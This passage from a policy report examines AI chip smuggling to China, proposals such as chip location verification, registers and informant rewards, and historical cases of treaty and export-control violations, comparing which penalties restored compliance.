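They reached this figure with a simulation of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud computing company, buy chips in bulk from server makers and forward some of them to China. The researchers assigned a range of plausible values to each unknown, such as the number of these companies and the size of their orders. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to see what totals resulted.

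As separate evidence, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. Some listings may have been scams, and several dealers may have advertised the same chips.

A newer estimate is much higher. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The table includes a third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, which Epoch AI used for comparison.

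| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI calculated its total in two ways. For the first, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

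The second adjustment matters most. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China and make up a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. It is 1.5 million if they make up 10%, and under 190,000 if they make up 80%. Epoch AI chose 25% as its central figure partly because about that share of tax evasion is detected, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders.

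Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. One involves the American server maker Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia's records of the company's sites covered only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but no court has found that they did, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

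For its second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Newspaper reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. This method gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same chips appear in both calculations. Epoch AI also averaged the two results, which gave a narrower range than either method alone, but averaging makes an estimate more precise only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons.

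Even the lower end of the range is a large amount of hardware. Prosecutors' cases also give some idea of how it moved.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the money for the scheme came from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Police also arrested Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong over related schemes, and the government seized over $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious brand.

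The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors accused a Super Micro co-founder and two other people with ties to the company of plotting to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion (Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The $2.5 billion covers everything the company sold to a suspect buyer in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although prosecutors believe that most of the $2.5 billion worth went there.

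This case also raises doubts about end-use checks. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators set out thousands of non-working copies of the servers for inspectors to see when the real ones were already in China. An inspector who only counted boxes would have found nothing wrong. To catch the trick, she would have to switch on a random sample of the machines and compare the identity stored in each chip with the sales records.

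On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) reports that the man, Greg Lui, allegedly shipped them in 2023 and 2024. If so, Chinese customers had been using the servers for about two years before the arrest, and punishing the exporter can't undo the training already done on them.

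#### Do these penalties deter smugglers?

A company such as Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice what it gained. Suppose a smuggling company makes 10 from a deal and, if convicted, keeps that money but pays a fine of 20. It ends up 10 worse off than if it had not smuggled, so *G* and *L* are both 10, and the chance of punishment has to exceed 50% to deter it. If the court also takes the profit, *L* rises to 20 and the threshold falls to about 33%. Both thresholds are higher than the 25% of smuggling that Epoch AI thinks is detected, and not all detected smuggling is punished.

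Prison makes *L* much larger for the individuals involved, but many brokers and buyers live in countries where American police cannot arrest them. A shell company has little to lose, because its owners can close it and open another.

The US government has also been inconsistent about which sales are dangerous. In announcing the case against Hsu in December 2025, prosecutors described the H100 and H200 as essential to modern military applications. But TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* points out that President Trump authorised Nvidia to sell chips to China despite the crackdown. The permission covered the H200. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, because licensing lets the government choose the customer. Still, officials in Malaysia or Singapore may wonder why their police should work to stop the smuggling of a chip that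 the US is willing to sell.

### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

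Both parts of the testimony could be true. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell the finished machines to cloud companies and resellers. If the law requires little checking beyond the first buyer, Nvidia can obey it and still not know where its chips end up. But US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks on buyers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Senators also questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

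Some chips reach Chinese companies without crossing China's border. CBS News found that Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). The Commerce Department now says that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need licences, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)). If the department considers only where a buyer is headquartered, and not who owns it, the exception could cover some of the firms CBS described.

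### Could the chips report where they are?

Grunewald and Fist propose that owners of controlled chips abroad should have to prove from time to time that the chips are not in China. One way is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted computer in a known place. The computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A chip that replies this quickly to a computer in Singapore cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,900 km away.

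A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, so honest owners with bad connections may fail the test. Nothing can make a chip look closer unless someone copies its secret key. A smuggler can disconnect the chip so that the test cannot locate it, but BIS would know which chip had stopped responding and who had bought it, and could refuse that buyer's next order.

The Chip Security Act would require something like this. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives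 put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

The bill might not bring in automatic location checks, because the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose other methods, such as "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company that knows when auditors will come can move chips in or out beforehand. The objection is sound, for the same reason that inspectors in Dresher's game have to choose their visits at random. Another option in the bill, a statement by the company that its chips are where they should be, is weaker still, because a smuggler can sign a false statement.

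The department would have up to a year after the Act becomes law to bring in the requirement. In November 2026, the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December.

### A register of chips

A chip register would record the serial number and owner of every controlled chip. As a first step, Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require companies to notify it whenever they export a controlled chip, re-export it or transfer its ownership, which BIS could do under existing law. If a chip then turned up in Shenzhen, investigators could look up its last registered owner and ask for an explanation.

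CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes allowing only certified distributors to sell the chips and only approved shipping companies to carry them. It also proposes electronic shipping documents, which would make it harder to change a server's description between the factory and the port.

The Megaspeed case suggests that such records could be useful. Reporters noticed the gap of 50,000 processors by comparing the company's imports with Nvidia's count at the company's sites. With a register, BIS could make the same comparison for every large buyer each month. Someone would still have to check that the registered chips exist, or false entries would hide the missing ones. Neither proposal is in force. Similar records could also help to find hidden data centres under an AI agreement.

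### Paying informants

A shipping clerk may know more about a smuggling scheme than a satellite can reveal, but can lose their job for reporting it. Grunewald and Fist suggest copying the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their evidence. It has paid more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion.

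The same shares would produce large rewards in chip cases. In one reported deal, a smuggler sold $103 million worth of servers. A fine of twice that would be $206 million, of which the informant would receive about $21 million to $62 million. This is a far better prospect than Russia's doping whistleblowers faced, though money would not protect an informant in China from the Chinese police. Large rewards may also attract false accusations, so investigators would need time to check them.

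Senators from both parties introduced a bill to create such a programme in April 2025. Grunewald and Fist also propose letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Cutting a large company off from American customers or suppliers can hurt it far more than a fine. Two older cases suggest when threatening to do this works.

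In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. The companies had told their governments that the equipment was a simpler type they could legally sell.

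An employee of a Japanese trading company that had worked on the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They investigated seriously only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with more evidence. By then, the machines had been in a Leningrad shipyard for years. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, which were harder to track, although some quieter submarines had entered service before the machines could have made a difference.

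A Tokyo court punished Toshiba Machine lightly, fining it two million yen, about $16,000, and giving two of its executives suspended prison sentences. The American response had much heavier consequences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in 1987 as Congress debated sanctions. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred both parent companies from most US government contracts for the same period.

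The milling machines had sold for about $17 million, while Toshiba as a whole sold more than $2 billion of goods a year in the United States, so the parent company stood to lose far more from the sale than it gained. But the managers who arranged it worked for a subsidiary that needed orders, and they had good reason to think nobody would find out. A heavy penalty on a parent company deters best if the parent watches its subsidiaries. After the scandal, Toshiba set up much stricter export checks, and Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five.

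### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephones and network equipment, secretly sold Iran systems containing American parts. A Reuters report and ZTE's American lawyer alerted investigators in 2012. In March 2017 the company pleaded guilty and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended $300 million on condition that ZTE comply with the settlement. ZTE also promised to discipline the employees responsible.

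ZTE broke that promise. It told the Commerce Department that it had disciplined dozens of employees, but most had received no reprimand and had kept their full bonuses. In April 2018, the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for the next seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it had stopped its main operations.

President Trump then intervened after an appeal from China's president, Xi Jinping. In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow in case it broke the rules again, and replace its board and senior managers. It also had to accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the ban in July.

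The fine had not been enough to make ZTE keep its promises, but the supply ban led it to accept a new board and outside monitors within about three months. The ban was so severe that the US government lifted it. It might have destroyed a company with about 75,000 employees, and it reduced sales for ZTE's American suppliers. A company that expects its government to negotiate such a ban away has less reason to fear it. Even so, the settlement left ZTE much worse off than if it had obeyed the 2017 agreement.

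The threat worked because ZTE was large, well known and dependent on American suppliers. A chip smuggler's shell company has no factories to close, and since 2018 Chinese companies have worked hard to replace American parts. The final buyers of smuggled chips are easier to threaten if they still want American software or access to American markets, but investigators first have to identify them.

### Do leaky controls still slow China down?

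Analysts disagree about whether the controls slow Chinese AI development enough to justify their cost, but no serious analyst argues that the controls stop every shipment.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that export controls considerably restrict China's supply of AI chips. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The smuggled computing power was about equal to what one American company, xAI, had at the time. China might have had fewer chips than the United States even without the controls, so they may not account for the whole gap between the two countries.

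The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, argues that China cannot replace the restricted chips with its own. It cites estimates that Huawei could produce 200,000 AI chips a year, when Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20, a weaker model designed to comply with the American rules, was 1.8 million. It also notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek's chief executive named export controls as the biggest barrier to Chinese progress. That remark is somewhat credible, because a Chinese company gains little by telling the American government that its controls work. The production figures are a less reliable guide to the future because Huawei is expanding.

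Critics argue that the controls encourage China to expand its own chip production. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, saying that they had shut Nvidia out of much of its Chinese market and pushed customers towards local rivals. Nvidia profits from selling to China, but the argument could still be right. A ban that slows China for three years but leaves it with a strong chip industry of its own could do the United States more harm than good.

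Prices also indicate how much the controls hurt buyers. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought lawfully in the United States and arrived within weeks. If so, a small Chinese company that wanted a few hundred chips suffered little. But markups varied among the deals Epoch AI lists. One dealer resold $180 million worth of equipment for $230 million, a markup of 28%, while another sold $50 million worth for $103 million. A company that wants 100,000 matching chips for one data centre will also find it harder to buy them from dealers who sell a few hundred at a time.

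Chinese developers can avoid smuggling by renting chips in other countries over the internet. This is generally lawful if the user is not under sanctions and does not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers do this. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates do not include rented chips, so Chinese companies' real disadvantage is probably smaller than the 9% figure suggests.

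Smuggling also depends on how strict the controls are. The Financial Times reported that after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in about three months. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July. Looser controls can therefore reduce smuggling without reducing the number of chips China gets.

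The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies by making large chip purchases slower, riskier and more expensive, but it is hard to say by how much. A simple comparison with American companies would not isolate the effect of the controls, because China has discouraged its own companies from buying some American chips and developers everywhere have learned to do more with less computing power.

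A promise never to carry out a particular training run would require much tighter control of hardware. The example in the first section used 10,000 chips for 90 days. Epoch AI puts the servers in the Super Micro case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 14 such runs at once if all of them reached China. Smuggling on that scale might have little effect on a policy meant to slow an industry that wants millions of chips, but it could defeat a ban on a single run.

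## Which penalties brought violators back into compliance?

A government may break an agreement even if it expects to be caught. In 1961 most of the debate about a nuclear test ban concerned how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *After Detection – What?* (1961) that detection does not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He wanted governments to plan their response to violations before they signed an agreement.

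Iklé distinguished restoring the military balance from punishing the violator. If one side secretly tests a weapon and the other then resumes its own testing, the violator has lost only the treaty. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's summary of the violator's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the deterrence condition, *L* is zero if the violator does equally well with or without the treaty. The threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) is then 1, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection and punishment are both certain.

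To deter such a violator, the injured states have to leave it worse off than before the treaty, for example by starting an arms build-up that it can't match. Doing so is expensive and dangerous for them too, so the violator may doubt they will do it. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also expected injured governments to hold back when punishment would endanger a policy they cared about more.

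### Persuasion or enforcement?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that deliberate violations, the kind Iklé assumed, are rare. It says breaches more often happen because the treaty's wording is unclear, the state lacks the money or officials to carry out its promise, or the change takes longer than the negotiators expected. For example, four years after countries signed an agreement to cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help.

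Chayes and Chayes recommend technical help, clearer rules and discussion, because punishing a state for lacking statisticians would achieve nothing. They also think treaties can survive some cheating, much as a speed limit still works when most drivers go slightly above it. They say their view that states usually comply is an assumption that nobody could test statistically.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compare this with a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. High compliance with undemanding treaties does not show that states would keep demanding ones without the threat of punishment.

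In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If cheating brings back high tariffs for two periods, neither country gains by cheating on a 5% cut. But even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty. A punishment deters cheating only if the violator loses at least as much from it as it gains by cheating, regardless of how much the violation harms anyone else.

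Both sides of the debate cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers. Until 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges were several times the legal limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see in port, and almost every owner installed them. Supporters of persuasion credit the easier inspection. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Inspection and detention probably both mattered, since a port has to identify a violating ship before detaining it.

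### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. A national defence would need huge radars that take years to build, so the treaty required new radars for detecting a missile attack to stand near a country's borders and face outward.

In July 1983 American intelligence analysts found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. The taller of its two main buildings eventually reached about 80 metres. Construction had probably started a year or two earlier, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), but analysts had had no particular reason to search the area.

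Soviet planners wanted a radar to close a gap in their warning system. A lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost without road or rail links. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon, citing two former Soviet arms control experts, writes that the planners chose Krasnoyarsk over Norilsk because of cost. They expected the Americans to notice the radar but treat it as a minor, technical breach. They had some reason to think so, because the United States had not objected when they built similar radars as far as 400 km inside the border.

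#### Six years of denials and offers

Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but Katayev (1986), a Soviet arms expert, wrote in an internal note that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward. The CIA had correctly identified the radar's purpose that June, according to the National Security Archive, but the report stayed secret until 2000. In public, the Reagan administration stressed the more alarming possibility that the radar was part of a national missile defence.

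Moscow tried to get something in return for giving up the radar, but the United States rejected each offer. In 1985 Moscow offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That September it proposed turning the site into an international space centre.

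According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, American negotiators declared at an August 1988 review of the ABM Treaty that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. They also threatened to declare the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to leave the treaty. By then pride was also an obstacle. An ambassador told the newspaper that the Americans were determined to make the Russians lose face, and the Russians were just as determined not to. But to make retreat easier, the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggests letting the Soviets salvage part of their investment for other uses and issuing a joint statement on the treaty.

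In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Koch and colleagues find this hard to believe, since Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum in 1987 on how to negotiate over the radar. But the story let the new leaders blame the army and their predecessors. Demolition began in May 1990.

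#### Why the Soviet Union gave way

Chayes and Chayes treat the Krasnoyarsk radar as an exception to their argument, because almost everyone regarded it as a deliberate breach. They add that the ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout and that the United States never seriously considered leaving. The two governments talked for six years, but the Soviet Union did not need help to understand or obey the rule. It gave way while the United States was withholding a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Gorbachev wanted.

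The United States did not apply this pressure consistently. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with existing agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States also imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome to American persistence combined with Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West, but nobody can tell from one case whether either would have been enough alone. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on long-range weapons in July 1991.

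### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The ban had no end date, but inspections stopped in 2001, ten years after the last missile was due to be destroyed.

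American officials believe that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s. As early as 2004, senior Russians were asking whether the United States also wanted to leave the treaty, according to an American statement published in The Moscow Times (2019). The United States raised the missile privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014.

The evidence came from American intelligence on flight tests. In 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher at a range well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at a range below 500 km. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range.

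Russia at first denied having any such missile. After the United States published the missile's Russian name in 2017, Russia admitted it existed but said its range was only 480 km. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile container. Most NATO members did not attend, and inspecting a parked launcher could not establish how far the missile could fly.

The United States said it had given Moscow the dates and coordinates of the tests, but it did not publish them. NATO as a whole did not say that Russia appeared to be breaking the treaty until July 2018, and its foreign ministers backed the American finding that December, according to a NATO timeline (2019). Russia also accused the United States of violations involving armed drones, target missiles for testing defences, and Mark 41 launchers at American missile defence sites in Europe, according to *Missile Misdemeanours*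 (2018), a report by the British House of Commons Defence Committee.

#### A penalty Russia could live with

In December 2017 the United States announced diplomatic, military and economic measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). It began research on its own missile and restricted exports to the company that made Russia's 9M729 missile. Washington had already sanctioned that company's parent in 2014, so the new restrictions probably did the company little further harm.

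A year later the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia did not, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. That month the United States tested a land-based missile that the treaty would have banned, firing it from a Mark 41 launcher. The test made Russia's complaint about those launchers seem less far-fetched, although the Pentagon said the ones in Europe were configured differently.

Leaving the treaty was the kind of response Iklé had warned about. It let the United States match Russia's missiles, but it also freed Russia from a promise it may have wanted to escape since 2004. If Russia preferred to have no treaty, then *L* was negative and ending the treaty rewarded the violation. Krepon suspects that Russian generals wanted back the missiles Gorbachev had given up, though he calls his explanation speculative. PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the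 Agreement* (2019) reports that the Trump administration had also come to see the treaty as too restrictive.

Russia offered not to deploy such missiles unless American ones appeared first, but by American accounts it had already deployed them. It dropped the offer in August 2025. That October, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If so, the American estimate of the missile's range was right, but the confirmation came six years after the treaty ended.

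### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its amendments banned production worldwide from 2010, with a few small exceptions. Old buildings and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but decline.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, since 2012. New production was the most likely explanation, because demolishing old buildings could not have released enough gas to cause such a sudden rise. Air reaching Hawaii also contained more CFC-11 when it carried other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.

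A year later Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used measurements from stations on South Korea's Jeju Island and Japan's Hateruma Island, and ran computer models of the wind backwards to find where the polluted air had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, which explained at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase. The rest could have come from places where no station was close enough to detect it.

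Air samples could identify the provinces responsible but not the factories. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, said that 18 Chinese companies had confirmed using CFC-11 in their foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. Reporters from the *New York Times* found similar evidence in Shandong.

Chinese officials then inspected more than a thousand foam companies, shut illegal plants and promised new monitoring stations. They found far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied and questioned whether Chinese factories could account for the rise. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, from about 13,000 a year between 2014 and 2017, and worldwide emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in one year. In 2020, after emissions had fallen, a court in Zhejiang jailed the head of a foam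 company for ten months.

#### Why emissions fell so quickly

The other countries asked China for information and discussed better monitoring, much as Chayes and Chayes recommend. They did not formally find China in breach of the protocol or impose a penalty. China had already accepted $150 million to close its CFC plants and was receiving more to phase out other chemicals, so it stood to lose aid. There is no public evidence that anyone persuaded China by threatening to withhold that aid.

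The foam companies, however, knowingly broke the law and stopped when the Chinese authorities began enforcing it. Persuading the government may therefore have worked because it could punish the companies. Downs and colleagues describe the Montreal Protocol as an undemanding treaty that mostly confirmed cuts producers were already willing to make. This helps explain why the government gave way so easily, since a few thousand tonnes of cheap foam chemical mattered to small factories but hardly to the Chinese state.

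### Twelve cases compared

The table covers governments and companies. It leaves out the alleged Chinese nuclear test, the Soviet tests near the 150-kilotonne limit and the Chinese swimmers, because nobody has established a deliberate violation in any of these cases. The times in the last column start when evidence first became available to other parties.

| Violation | First evidence | Formal finding | Penalty | Outcome | Years elapsed |
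|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Satellite images, 1983 | United States only, 1985 | Delay of a treaty Moscow wanted | Admitted and dismantled | 6 to agreement, 7 to demolition |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Intelligence on flight tests, public in 2014 | United States, 2014; NATO support, 2018 | Trade limits; US withdrawal | Treaty collapsed; Russia kept the missile | 5 to collapse |
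| CFC-11 from eastern China | Air measurements, 2018 | None against China | China punished companies | Emissions fell | 1 |
| Syria's hidden chemical weapons | Gaps in its declaration, 2014 | OPCW, 2020 | Lost vote; air strikes | New government opened sites | 12, unfinished |
| Libya's hidden mustard agent | New government's disclosure, 2011 | None | None | Declared | Under 1 |
| Russia's use of Novichok | Samples from Salisbury, 2018 | None by the OPCW | Sanctions; lost Council seat | Denial continues | 8, no return |
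| Iraq's banned weapons | UN inspections, 1991 | Security Council | Oil embargo; air strikes | Partial admissions, then war | 4 to admit biological weapons |
| North Korea's plutonium | Samples, 1992 | IAEA, 1993 | None from the Security Council | Temporary freeze | 2 to freeze, no return |
| Romania's secret plutonium | New government's request, 1992 | IAEA | None | Disclosed | Under 1 |
| Russian state doping | Insiders, public in 2014 | WADA, 2015 | Partial sports bans | Agency non-compliant again | 12, unfinished |
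| Toshiba Machine's Soviet sale | Insider's report, 1985 | Tokyo court, 1988 | Fine; US import ban | Stricter export checks | About 2 |
| ZTE's sales to Iran | News report and company lawyer, 2012 | Guilty plea, 2017 | Fines, then supply ban | New board and monitors | 6 |

The recent AI chip smuggling cases are missing because the courts have not finished with them.

### What the returns to compliance have in common

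The penalties that worked best took away something the violator wanted and could get back by complying. Gorbachev wanted a nuclear arms treaty, and ZTE needed American parts. But Syria's vote at the OPCW mattered little to Assad, and Russia may have been glad to see the INF Treaty end. A violator also has no reason to change if it expects the penalty to continue whatever it does.

Violators were also more likely to return to compliance when their leaders could do so without incriminating themselves. The Soviet Union, Syria, Libya and Romania corrected deliberate violations only under new leaders, who could blame the old ones. China kept the same government but could blame private companies. No penalty in the twelve cases made a national leader fully undo a deliberate violation that he had ordered himself. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and North Korea under the Kims came closest, with partial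 admissions and a temporary freeze. This is discouraging for designers of penalties, because the other parties to a treaty usually cannot change the violator's government.

At Krasnoyarsk and in the ZTE case, the violator and its allies also could not block the penalty. The United States could refuse to conclude a treaty or ban exports on its own, whereas Russia could veto Security Council action on Syria. Koch and colleagues likewise find that agreements between two states are easier to enforce than agreements among many. But Russia could not block Syria's suspension from the OPCW or the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, and neither brought the violator back into compliance, since even a penalty that nobody can veto fails if the violator doesn't mind it.

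Military threats may also explain why some violators complied. Koch and colleagues studied the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq, North Korea and Germany's rearmament after the First World War, and concluded that the threat of attack or occupation may be the most effective way to move an unwilling state. Assad's decision to surrender most of his chemicals in 2013 fits this, but American air strikes in 2017 did not prevent the chemical attack on Douma a year later. Attacking a nuclear power would be far more dangerous, and the Soviet Union gave up its radar without such a threat.

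Twelve cases are too few to establish a rule. In four of them the violator was the Soviet Union or Russia, so those four may reflect how one country behaves more than how penalties work in general. Some cases also have several possible explanations. At Krasnoyarsk, a new leader, a withheld treaty and a shrinking military budget all made demolition more likely.

The cases are also a biased sample. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only known violations, so their evidence cannot show how often the fear of a penalty prevented one. Small breaches that officials settled quietly rarely become well known, which probably makes persuasion look less effective than it is. The sample also omits undetected cheating, which may include governments' best-planned violations. An analyst who drew up the same table in 2010 would have left out Libya, because nobody outside the country had found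 the mustard agent it was hiding.

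## Could a forbidden AI training run be detected?

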